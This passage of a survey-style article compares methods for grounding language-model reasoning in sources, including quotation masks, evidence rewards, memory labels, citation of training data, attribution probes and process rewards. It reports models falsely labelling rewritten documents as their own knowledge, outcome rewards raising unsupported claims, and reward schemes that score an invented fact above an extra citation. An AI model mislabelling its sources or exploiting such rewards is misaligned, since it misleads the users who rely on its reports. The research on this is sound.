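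To find out what went wrong in the reasoning version, they took responses with correct math and cut them off where the model began to look up the key. They then inserted the correct key and the exact beginning of its entry, so the model only had to copy the string. The table shows the percentage of correct strings.

| Model | Length of input (tokens) | Direct | After reasoning | With the start of the entry inserted |
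|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 4,000–32,000 | 72.9 | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| | 64,000–128,000 | 37.0 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,000–32,000 | 80.6 | 27.1 | 40.7 |
| | 64,000–128,000 | 25.5 | 2.2 | 7.9 |

The inserted text helped Llama somewhat and Qwen3 hardly at all. In one case, Qwen3 wrote the same wrong string with and without it. Whitecross and Rahimi suspect that the model's own reasoning is a distraction that interferes with copying. The order of information in the prompts may be a simpler cause as well. Some of the direct prompts gave the key before the list, so the model could pick out the right entry as it read. It could not do this when it still had to calculate the key.

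Random strings are an extreme case, since one wrong character makes the answer wrong and nothing in the string is predictable. Similar errors also occur in more ordinary tasks. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose input keeps growing, includes cases where a model found the correct evidence but later copied a value incorrectly in its reasoning or code.

#### The decoding mask

RecaLLM prevents copying errors by restricting which tokens the model can write. The model opens a quotation with a special marker whenever it wants to consult the text. Until it writes the closing marker, every token has to continue an exact match. If *c* is the text that the model may quote from and *r* is the quotation so far, the allowed tokens are

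- *A*(*c*, *r*) = every token *v* for which *r* followed by *v* occurs somewhere in *c*

The closing marker is also allowed at any point. A program sets the scores of all other tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. Suppose the text contains only these two sentences, and each word or full stop is one token:

> Mills was born in Deptford. Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames.

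| Quotation so far | Allowed next, besides the closing marker |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Any token in the text |
| Deptford | "." or "lies" |
| Deptford lies | "on" |
| Deptford lies on the | "south" |

The word "River" also follows "the" in this text, but "Deptford lies on the River" occurs nowhere, so the mask blocks "River" here. Suppose that after "Deptford" the model would give "is" a probability of 60%, "lies" 20%, and the full stop and the closing marker 10% each. The mask removes "is", and the probabilities of the other three rise to 50%, 25% and 25%. The program works out the mask while the model computes its scores, so masking barely slows generation.

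The mask guarantees only that the quoted words occur in the text in that order. The Walker Pond sentence would pass, and so would a misleading fragment. For example, the model could quote "Mills was born in Leeds" from "Some websites wrongly claim that Mills was born in Leeds". The model can also quote its own earlier output, so it could invent a birthplace in one step and quote it in the next. Outside the markers it writes freely, so a conclusion may not follow from the quotation before it.

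#### Training and reward

Choosing what to quote is a matter of training. Six models wrote reasoning traces, and GPT-5.2 rewrote those with correct answers so that facts from the input became exact quotations. After fine-tuning on these (1,795 traces, some held back for validation), the model practised with GRPO on 20,000 examples of ten kinds. Some of these, such as short math problems, require no quotation, which teaches the model when not to quote. If *a* is the answer score and *e* the evidence score, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

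- reward = 0.2 × format + 0.4 × (*a* + *e*)/2 + 0.4 × (√((*a* + 0.01)(*e* + 0.01)) − 0.01)

The square root is small if either score is small. A correct answer with no relevant quotation (*a* = 1, *e* = 0) earns about 0.44 in the right format, while a score of 0.5 on both earns 0.60.

The evidence score depends on how many characters the quotations share with the marked passages. For multi-hop questions, an overlap F1 of 0.4 earns full marks, so quoting 100 characters of a 400-character passage is enough. The score also drops if the model quotes too often. On a multi-hop question, the model can use four quotations, plus another four per 1,024 tokens, without penalty. Every additional four per 1,024 tokens halve the score, so a 1,024-token trace with 16 quotations keeps a quarter of it. Early in training, the models wrote 20 to 40 quotations per response. This soon fell to between five and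 seven, while the overlap with the marked passages rose.

With this training, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 81.8 to 92.8 on RULER, a mostly synthetic test of long inputs, and from 37.4 to 53.5 on HELMET, which has more realistic tasks. It improved even on inputs of 128,000 tokens, although its training inputs were at most about 10,000 tokens long. Llama 3.1 8B made a similar gain on HELMET overall, but its summarisation score fell from 39.2 to 31.0.

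Whitecross and Rahimi also trained one version without the evidence reward and another without the mask. These are the scores on several of the ten kinds of task, with the average over all ten:

| Task | Full method | No evidence reward | No mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop questions | 63.4 | 53.8 | 69.5 |
| Multi-hop questions | 62.2 | 54.8 | 70.2 |
| Copying a string, key given | 96.7 | 94.8 | 89.5 |
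| Copying a string after a math problem | 92.8 | 88.6 | 72.1 |
| Answering with document citations | 61.8 | 51.6 | 58.1 |
| Average of all ten | 71.3 | 65.5 | 69.4 |

The evidence reward mattered more on average, though the version without it also lacked the penalties for excessive and malformed quotations. The mask was valuable when the answer was a string to copy. However, the model did 8 points better without it on multi-hop questions, and also did better without it on HELMET's retrieval questions (78.3 versus 69.4). Whitecross and Rahimi attribute this to the flexibility of unconstrained writing. The mask also makes it hard to recover from a bad start to a quotation, because after a few words the model can usually only continue in one way or stop. Guaranteeing exact quotations therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat on questions like the one about Mills. Answer scores can't show whether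 the unmasked model makes more unsupported claims.

### ReFact: quoting enough to answer the question

Jin and colleagues designed ReFact to teach a model when to quote and how much. They gave Gemini 3.1 the marked supporting facts for questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and instructed it to write training traces with a quotation before every claim that these facts support. Each quotation could be anything from a single name to part of a paragraph. The quotations are numbered in order of appearance, so a tag such as "evidence 2" doesn't identify a passage, and the reader has to search for the quoted words.

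The researchers kept the traces that passed four checks. They then scattered the relevant passages through unrelated novels and journal articles, which made inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to write the traces from these longer inputs. The same four checks supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning:

| Reward | Weight | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.1 | The markers are complete and correctly numbered |
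| Accuracy | 0.5 | The answer matches the dataset's |
| Traceability | 0.1 | All quoted text occurs in the marked supporting facts |
| Answerability | 0.3 | Another model can find the correct answer from the quotations alone |

Traceability is stricter than CARE's retrieval reward. It would reject a quotation of the Walker Pond sentence, which CARE's reward would accept, because that sentence is in the input but not in the marked facts. A trace that quotes only Mills's birthplace would still pass traceability. Answerability should catch that trace, since the birthplace alone doesn't identify the nearby river. But GPT-4o performs the answerability check, and it may well have learned from its training data that Deptford is on the Thames, so an incomplete set of quotations could pass.

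The table gives average F1 on LongBench, a collection of question sets with long inputs, and on LV-Eval, which varies the input length from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each of the last three rows adds to the row above.

| Training | 4B, LongBench | 4B, LV-Eval | 8B, LongBench | 8B, LV-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.7 | 56.0 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning on answers only | 52.2 | 36.8 | 56.3 | 42.6 |
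| Fine-tuning on traces with unnumbered quotations | 52.9 | 38.0 | 56.1 | 45.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the full traces | 54.1 | 39.3 | 57.0 | 47.3 |
| Format and accuracy rewards | 54.8 | 39.8 | 57.5 | 48.1 |
| Traceability reward | 54.4 | 40.9 | 56.5 | 47.3 |
| Answerability reward | 55.3 | 41.9 | 58.4 | 49.1 |

Adding the traceability reward by itself lowered the average in three of the four columns, all except the 4B model on LV-Eval. Then adding the answerability reward raised all four averages, by 0.9 to 1.9 points. A plausible reason is that a model can satisfy traceability by quoting very little, or by quoting marked facts it doesn't use, whereas answerability requires the quotations to be sufficient to answer the question. Together, the two rewards raised the averages by 0.5 to 2.1 points over the format and accuracy rewards alone.

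Numbering the quotations also helped a little. Without numbers, scores were 0.9 to 1.4 points lower and the models wrote about 50% more quotations. As with CARE, no version was trained on the same traces with the quotations removed. The answers-only version lacks both the reasoning and the quotations, so its lower scores don't isolate the effect of quoting.

#### Did the models follow the passages?

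After training, the models' quotations matched the marked evidence with an F1 of 45.2 for the 4B model, up from 36.4, and 51.0 for the 8B model, up from 41.2. The 4B model also quoted nine facts per trace instead of 25, and the 8B model seven instead of 22. An F1 near 50 still means the models missed much of the marked evidence, quoted a good deal outside it, or both.

ConFiQA measures one kind of unsupported claim more directly, because answers from a model's memory contradict the passages. Jin and colleagues also tested CARE and LongFaith, which cites passages by number, on the same base models. The table shows how often, in percent, each gave the remembered answer.

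| Model | Single-hop, 4B | Single-hop, 8B | Multi-hop, 4B | Multi-hop, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.1 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 22.3 |
| LongFaith | 14.2 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| CARE | 12.8 | 14.6 | 18.3 | 19.4 |
| ReFact | 11.6 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 18.2 |

Comparing CARE and ReFact, which quote evidence, with LongFaith, which cites passage numbers, is the closest these experiments come to testing quotations against passage numbers. On single-hop questions, both quoting methods reverted to memory less often than LongFaith. On multi-hop questions, CARE did slightly worse than LongFaith, and the 8B version of ReFact did about as well. The methods also differ in their training traces and rewards, so even the single-hop advantage may not come from quoting.

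Most of the improvement in exact answers on ConFiQA had little to do with models relying less on memory. For the 4B model on single-hop questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the answer in the passage rose by 17.1 points, from 51.9% to 69.0%, but the share of remembered answers fell by only 5.5 points. Shorter, cleaner answers probably explain much of the difference.

GPT-5.4 also graded the reasoning traces, and ReFact did best on "hallucination" and other criteria. The hallucination grade is not a count of unsupported claims, because the judge is instructed to deduct marks for irrelevant facts even if they appear in the passages, and to expect a high grade when the answer is correct and the evidence sufficient. These instructions favor short traces with correct answers. None of the experiments with CARE, RecaLLM or ReFact measured the share of reasoning steps that lack support.

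### What quoting costs

Quotations take up tokens, but a trace that quotes need not be longer overall. These are the average F1 scores and reasoning lengths on LongBench:

| Model | 4B, F1 | 4B, tokens | 8B, F1 | 8B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.0 | 969 | 56.0 | 1,177 |
| LongFaith | 51.2 | 441 | 53.5 | 646 |
| CARE | 52.3 | 1,641 | 56.2 | 1,204 |
| ReFact | 55.3 | 401 | 58.4 | 677 |

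ReFact's traces were 42% to 59% shorter than the untrained models', although the reward has no term for length. The style of the training traces probably affects length more than the form of the citation does. For both LongFaith and ReFact, the model that wrote the traces was given the relevant evidence and did not have to search for it. CARE's traces began as DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, and a second model then added sentences to it.

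On the harder LongBench v2, ReFact saved tokens without improving the answers. The 4B model used 944 tokens instead of 3,045 and scored 27.6% instead of 27.7%. The 8B model used 1,796 instead of 3,135 and scored 35.4% instead of 35.9%.

Reasoning models also copy a great deal from the prompt without being trained to quote. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave seven of these models arithmetic problems hidden in long texts and measured the share of three-token sequences in each reasoning trace that also occurred in the prompt. As the prompt grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, this share rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5, which copied least, and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

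Heavy copying was associated with wrong answers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 copied little, it solved 55% to 64% of the problems and used about 21,000 tokens. In the traces with the most copying, it solved none and used over 58,000. Correct traces also contained more of the relevant text and less of the rest. In one case from another test, an untrained model used its whole budget of 16,384 tokens copying the input and never answered.

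Fang and colleagues then trained models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters, the last two larger than most in this field, to copy more selectively. Their reward has no quotation markers and simply compares the trace with the relevant and irrelevant parts of the prompt:

- reward = accuracy + 0.1 × overlap with relevant text − 0.3 × overlap with irrelevant text

They compared this with a reward for accuracy alone and with a version without the penalty. The scores are averages over four tests with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The last column gives the 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning length on RULER.

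| Reward | 9B | 27B | 35B | Tokens, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 78.5 | 80.6 | 80.2 | 2,808 |
| With credit for relevant text | 73.4 | 78.2 | 78.5 | 5,727 |
| With credit and penalty | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.3 | 2,066 |

Credit for copying relevant text, when used alone, made all three models worse and doubled the length of their reasoning. Similarly, ReFact's traceability reward tended to lower scores when used without the answerability check. The penalty alone also lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's average, to 72.0, which Fang and colleagues attribute to a loss of useful copying along with useless copying.

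## Marking steps that come from the model's own memory

A model that answers without passages has no source text to number or quote. If George Mills's birthplace is in its memory, it can only state the fact and mark it as recalled.

Writing facts down seems to help a model recall others. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning lets models reach correct answers they almost never give without it, mostly because they recall more, not because they break the question into parts. The extra tokens give the model room for more computation, and a related fact in the trace can help it recall the one it needs. However, models reached the correct answer less often when the trace had an invented fact in the middle. By default, reasoning models also don't recall facts as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning on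 questions without documents improved their recall.

### Memory and reason tokens

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Memory and Reasoning Ability in Large Language Models*, trained models to label each step as recall or reasoning. GPT-4o prepared the training data in two roles:

1. As the reasoning model, it works through a question and marks each step as "memory" if it needs a fact and "reason" if it doesn't.
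2. It rewrites each memory step as a question, such as "What were the Roman Colosseum games?"
3. As the knowledge model, it answers these questions, and the answers replace the original memory steps.
4. A smaller model, the student, learns to write the finished traces, with special memory or reason tokens before each step.

A student might answer the Mills question like this:

> Step 1. George Mills was born in Leeds. *(Memory)*
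>
> Step 2. Leeds lies on the River Aire. *(Memory)*
>
> Step 3. The body of water near his birthplace is the River Aire. *(Reason)*

All three labels are right, but the answer is wrong, because a step can be correctly labeled as memory even when the recalled fact is false. The training data adds another risk, because GPT-4o supplied the facts in its memory steps. If the student model never learned one of these facts, the example may teach it to write something plausible after the memory token.

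The tests were StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that need several facts, and two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA, the second of which is about common misconceptions. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 82.3% correct answers, close to GPT-4o's 84.2% with a step-by-step prompt. Shuffling the labels in the training data lowered LLaMA-3.1-8B's average to 79.8% and the older LLaMA-2-7B's from 73.4% to 66.8%. These accuracy results don't show whether the traces contained fewer false or unsupported claims.

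On two of the tests, Jin, Luo and colleagues also trained students on the same steps without any special tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Student and test | No tokens | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 78.3 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 82.6 | 84.0 | 86.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 68.2 | 65.1 | 71.1 |
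| LLaMA-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 70.1 | 70.8 | 78.6 |

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, about a third of the gain remained when the labels were shuffled, so some of it may come from the extra tokens themselves rather than their meaning. The differences are also small in absolute terms. TruthfulQA's test set had about 163 questions, so 2.6 points is about four answers. The scores with correct labels are slightly inflated because they use whichever number of tokens per step did best on the test.

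GPT-4o-mini judged whether the labels fitted the steps. It agreed with 89% to 94% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's memory labels, depending on the test, but only 71% to 78% of its reason labels. An untrained LLaMA-3.1-8B with one worked example in its prompt did nearly as well on memory labels in two of the tests but answered only 54% to 58% of the questions correctly, so a model can evidently label its steps well and still get many answers wrong.

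The labels also let the researchers sort errors by type. GPT-4o classified 98.3% of the trained model's wrong answers on StrategyQA as reasoning errors, and about 79% on the other two tests. For example, one question was where a revolving door also serves as a security measure. The model stated accurate facts about such doors but failed to conclude that the answer was a bank. REVEAL's annotators, by contrast, found far more problems in facts than in logic, but they compared every factual step with Wikipedia. GPT-4o looked only at wrong answers. It had also supplied the facts the trained model learned from, so it may have overlooked mistakes that the two models share.

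### Citing the training data

The word "memory" gives a reader nothing to open. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to replace it with the name of a training document:

1. They built 100,000 short documents from biographies of invented people. Each document mixes facts about two to four people, and each fact occurs in only one document. An identifier such as "bro-goo-aus-joh" joins the first three letters of their surnames.
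2. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on these documents with the identifiers inserted.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents, so that it learned to give an answer followed by an identifier.
4. They tested it on the other half. A program allowed only identifiers that exist.

The position of the identifier strongly affected how often the model cited the right document. With one identifier at the start or end of each document, the model rarely did so in the test. Khalifa and colleagues suspect that it had linked the identifier to the whole document, while each test question concerned a single fact. With an identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those, so it got both right on about 42% of all questions. With random numbers as identifiers,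 it answered 95.9% correctly but cited the right document for only 39.8% of those.

Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single identifier at the end could also work if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it, but this made answers longer. The model also had to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Copying facts into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

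Because each fact occurs in only one document, the document that supports an answer is also the one the model learned it from. On the web, thousands of pages may state the same fact, so a model could cite a page that supports its answer but did not influence it.

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used real text instead of invented biographies, with document titles as identifiers. Adding the title to each passage, which they call passive indexing, hardly worked outside Wikipedia. In active indexing, a language model also writes practice questions from the documents. Some name a title and ask about that document's content, and others ask for an answer that combines several documents and cites their titles. These exercises added about seven times as much text as the original documents. The results are percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, and each test has its own measure of correctness.

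| Source of the documents | Citation precision, passive | Citation precision, active | Answer correctness, passive | Answer correctness, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 27.6 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 8.9 | 29.3 | 14.5 | 17.6 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| Newly written documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 31.9 |

Even after active indexing, about 70% of the citations were wrong. Wikipedia titles are easier to guess because they often name the subject of the question. GPT-4.1 had a citation precision of 23.0% on Wikipedia and zero on the web pages and papers. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4.1 because its citations were not restricted to existing titles, and a language model had written many of the web pages' titles for the experiment.

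Another test, on the newly written documents alone, compared remembering an identifier with using it. The actively trained model named a document's title 95.2% of the time when given the full document, but only 54.2% of the time when given a question and its own answer. Repeating the passive data more often raised the full-document rate from 27.0% to 74.6% but lowered the question-and-answer rate from 7.8% to 6.0%.

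Huang and colleagues also compared these citations with ordinary retrieval. Citing from memory did better than retrieval when the search results were poor and worse when they were good. Combining the two generally worked best.

### Citing memory when retrieval falls short

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*, cite both retrieved documents and the model's own memory in one answer. Their training method, INTRALIGN, needs no identifiers in the pretraining data. The model reviews the retrieved documents, draws on its own memory, and writes a numbered list of references. Each reference is either an extract from a document or a passage from memory with a confidence score. The answer cites these references by number.

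For one question, the model must name the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A retrieved document gives the location as Maastricht, in the Netherlands, but doesn't include the capital. The model adds a second reference from memory, "The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam", with a confidence of 0.8, and cites both.

The researchers test what the model knows by having it write, without any sources, several short documents and several direct answers to each training question. If any of these is correct, they assume the model knows the answer. The share of documents containing the correct answer becomes the confidence score that the model learns to report. This score comes from the model's own recall, unlike the facts in the memory-token method. GPT-4o then writes the example responses, and filters remove wrong answers and unsupported citations. About 1,000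 examples were enough to train Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

The table shows answer accuracy in two situations. In the first, no retrieved document contains the answer, but the model has shown that it can give the answer from memory. In the second, a retrieved document contains the answer, but the model can't give it from memory.

| Method | Only memory has it, 8B | Only memory has it, 70B | Only a document has it, 8B | Only a document has it, 70B |
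|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites documents only (FRONT) | 48.6 | 56.1 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Recites from memory only | 61.5 | 44.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| INTRALIGN's format, prompt only | 49.3 | 57.3 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| INTRALIGN | 62.2 | 75.6 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

INTRALIGN's advantage is that it does well in both situations. When only memory had the answer, the 8-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing over simple recitation.

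In its citation scores for the same situation, passages from memory supported 72.7% of the sentences that cited them for the smaller model and 89.8% for the larger one, compared with 59.1% and 62.0% for extracts from documents. Because the model wrote the memory passages itself, their scores measure whether a sentence is consistent with the passage it cites, not whether the passage is true. For example, a false passage about Leeds would fully support a false sentence about Leeds.

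The confidence scores come closer to measuring whether a reference is correct. The researchers compared the average confidence of a group of references with the share that were entirely correct. If references with a confidence of 0.8 are correct 70% of the time, the gap is 0.1. INTRALIGN's average gap was 0.11 for the smaller model and 0.09 for the larger, only slightly better than the 0.13 and 0.12 with prompting. A label such as "memory, 0.8" is still more useful to a reader than "memory" alone.

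The models sometimes rewrote a retrieved document and labelled it as their own knowledge, which Shen and colleagues call plagiarism. To detect this, the researchers looked at questions that the model couldn't answer by itself and counted passages labelled as memory that contained the answer. The rate was 5.4% for the smaller trained model and 10.5% for the larger, compared with 14.3% and 11.1% with prompting alone. The true rates are uncertain because a model may know something that it failed to recall in a few attempts. The researchers chose not to penalise the behaviour, arguing that a good rewrite helps the user, but the false label misleads readers who rely on it.

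### Reading the source from the model's internal state

A mislabelled step may differ from a correctly labelled one inside the model, even though the two look the same in the output. Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from these numbers. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to predict whether a name in the output came from the context or from memory.

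The researchers needed examples in which the model could get a name from only one source. They took a name from a Wikipedia passage and tested whether the model could produce it without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, which left memory as the only source. If it couldn't, they left the name in, which made the passage the source. In both cases the model then had to complete a sentence with the name. This gave about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

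The best probes reached a macro-F1 of 0.95 to 0.96 on new examples when applied to the last token of the name. A simple linear probe applied to the first generated token scored 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers given only the passage text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording provides some of the information needed for the classification, but not most of it.

The linear probe was 92% to over 99% accurate on two other question sets. However, one set always supplied a relevant paragraph and the other never did, so a probe that only detected the presence of a document would also do well. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random paragraphs. The probe still classified 92% of the answers as coming from memory. In a harder test, the unrelated paragraph happened to contain the answer, and the linear probe's score dropped to 0.724. A more complex probe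 fell to 0.541, close to chance.

The model made more errors when it used the wrong source. Its error rate was up to 70% higher when it knew the answer but followed an irrelevant passage, and about 30% higher when it needed the passage but used its memory. Many answers from the right source were also wrong, so the probe can't replace fact-checking.

### Could a probe check a model's labels?

A probe would be most useful if models label their sources by guesswork. Afendulev and colleagues studied four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to test what these labels depend on. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for each token and can use them when processing later tokens. The researchers let the model answer a question, changed some of the stored results, and then asked the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

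In one test, the document stated that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the document with one about Canada. The model could quote the new document but still named the document as its source. Changing or removing the document never changed the source that any of the four models reported.

The researchers then took two runs in which the model answered "Paris", one with a document that said so and one with a sentence about snow. They copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run to the other, and the report switched every time. The models' reports therefore depended on something recorded while they answered, rather than on comparing the answer with the document afterward.

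That record may show only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. The experiments don't settle whether the model used the document, although changing the same part of the stored results while the model was answering also changed the source of the answer in 51% to 85% of cases. They also used short dialogues about simple facts, and excluded runs in which the model didn't give the expected report. A probe and a model's labels could agree and both be wrong if they draw on the same record.

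A report may also become less reliable with time. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, had six open models read some words from the user and produce others themselves. When asked straight away, the models always recognised their own words. When asked after a whole block of words, without feedback, they recognised only 38% of their own and 76% of the user's. This result favours labelling each step as the model writes it over asking for all the labels at the end, although remembering who wrote a word is different from knowing whether a fact came from a passage.

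Even a good probe would raise many false alarms if most labels were right. If 100 of 1,000 labels were wrong, a probe with 92% accuracy would flag 92 of them, but also 72 of the 900 correct ones. At 72% accuracy, roughly the probe's score with the misleading paragraphs, it would flag 72 wrong labels and 252 correct ones. Real traces may resemble the misleading paragraphs, because search results often mention the right name in the wrong context. A developer could still use the flags to choose which steps to check against a source.

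The training examples also leave out cases where the passage and the model's memory both contain the fact, which is where a check would matter most. The probe assigned 87.1% of such answers to the context, but no one knows the right label for them. Finding out would take an experiment that removes one of the sources. The probe also needs access to the model's hidden states and a clear name to examine, and each model needs its own probe.

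Inference steps are hard to mark too, because a step marked "reason" can also draw on memory. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in OLMo 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with public training data. For each token, they compared the model's 20 most likely choices with how often each one follows the same words in the training data. They made similar comparisons with words in the question and in earlier steps. In one trace, the model counted the word "pitanga" in a list and wrongly wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The error matched a common phrase in the training data much more closely than anything in the question.

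Across the tasks, the immediately preceding words were the strongest influence on up to 67% of wrong tokens. This finding is based on correlations, so it doesn't prove that memorised phrases caused the errors. The method also needs a searchable copy of the training data, which Li and colleagues found for only two families of models.

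## Rewarding supported steps in reinforcement learning

CARE and ReFact reward exact quotations, which a program can check, but models paraphrase their sources in most reasoning. To reward a paraphrased step, the developer needs a verifier, which slows training and which the model can exploit. The main argument for using one anyway is that outcome rewards make reasoning less well supported.

### Do outcome rewards increase unsupported reasoning?

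Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, tested six pairs of released models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and reported that the reasoning models hallucinated more than the ordinary ones on all three benchmarks used. They also examined 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of R1's mistakes to a wrong step in its reasoning.

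This is weak evidence about outcome rewards. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was fine-tuned on R1's traces and had no reinforcement learning of its own. The benchmarks count false answers, not steps that lack a source. The 200 questions also exclude those that R1 got right and V3 got wrong.

Li and Ng add a mathematical argument about a model that answers correctly with probability *p* and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When *p* is small, most attempts provide no training signal. The variance of the signal, relative to the square of its mean, is (1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 0.01 that ratio is 99, so learning is very unstable. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change. The model also has to keep trying improbable outputs to find the rewarded ones, which Li and Ng link to hallucination. The argument explains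 why learning from rare successes is difficult, but it does little to explain why a model would invent steps on the way to a correct answer.

A survey from October 2026 found no matched comparison that establishes such a trade-off. A matched comparison would start from one model and train it with and without the reward. Pham and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind with GRACE, their benchmark of unfaithful steps. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO, first with a reward for the answer alone and then with an added process reward from a model trained on GRACE's labels. Two larger models judged what share of each trace's steps were faithful to the passages.

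| Model | Reward | Answer F1, logic | Answer F1, evidence | Faithful steps, Qwen judge | Faithful steps, Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| | Answer | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Answer and process | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3 | 74.3 |
| | Answer | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7 | 75.6 |
| | Answer and process | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7 | 76.2 |
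| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| | Answer | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1 | 77.5 |
| | Answer and process | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1 | 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, faithfulness fell from 67.7 to 63.6 for the smallest model (1.7B), while its answers improved a great deal. The 8B model lost one or two points of faithfulness, and the 4B model gained slightly. Adding the process reward raised faithfulness and answer scores for all three models, though the 4B model's faithfulness rose by only about a point. The Qwen judge and a model from the Gemma judge's family had helped label the process reward's training data, so the gains may partly reflect preferences that the judges and the reward share. This concern doesn't apply to the 1.7B model's drop under the answer reward alone, because no judge was used in that training run.

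The clearest case against outcome rewards comes from medicine. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent that searches medical sources and then answers exam questions. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was 69.6%, and 16.5% of its claims had no citation or cited something that didn't support them. Further training with an outcome reward raised accuracy to 74.6%, but also raised the share of such claims to 31.8%. A 14B version showed the same pattern, with the share of such claims rising from 15.2% to 30.5%.

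*Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence to the contrary. In some runs, a 7B model wrote a plan, its reasoning and an answer, and was rewarded only for a correct answer and correct format. The share of traces that a judge accepted as faithful still rose, from 68.5% to 82.6% on MuSiQue and from 84.5% to 93.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The untrained model already followed the format more than 90% of the time, so better formatting can't explain most of the increase.

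The difference may depend on how often the model can answer correctly from memory. The medical agent still answered 69.4% of questions correctly when the researchers replaced its search results with irrelevant ones, so it could often earn the reward without using evidence. MuSiQue questions are harder to answer from memory, so reading the passages carefully may be the easiest way to earn the reward. Nobody has tested this explanation, and it doesn't account for the drop in the 1.7B model, which was also given questions of this kind. The experiments do show that outcome rewards can make reasoning less well supported, though they don't always do so.

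### CRAFT: scoring the plan, the sources and the reasoning

CRAFT, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, divides each response into four fields. For the George Mills question, a response might read:

> Plan: Where was George Mills born? Which body of water is near that place?
>
> Cited documents: 1, 2
>
> Reasoning: Document 1 says that Mills was born in Deptford. Document 2 says that Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames.
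>
> Answer: River Thames

The model has to list its documents before it reasons, and may then cite only those. The total reward is the sum of four scores with equal weight:

- reward = format + documents + answer + faithfulness

| Score | How it is worked out |
|---|---|
| Format | 1 if every field is present and in order, otherwise 0 |
| Documents | 1 if the list matches the marked supporting passages exactly, 0.5 if it only overlaps with them, 0 if it misses them all |
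| Answer | 1 if the answer matches the dataset's, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles, otherwise 0 |
| Faithfulness | The share of four checks that the response passes |

A response in the wrong format also gets 0 for its documents and answer, but it keeps its faithfulness score. A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, makes the four checks and answers yes or no to each:

1. Does the reasoning follow the sub-questions in the plan?
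2. Does the reasoning cite at least one document, and only documents on the list?
3. Does the answer follow from the reasoning?
4. Do the cited documents support the claims in the reasoning?

Equal weights can, oddly, penalize an unnecessary citation more than an invented fact. Suppose one response to the Mills question is flawless except that it also lists the passage on pondweed. It gets 0.5 for its documents and 3.5 in total. Another response lists the right two documents but claims that Mills was born in Greenwich, and still reaches the Thames. It fails only the fourth check and gets 3.75.

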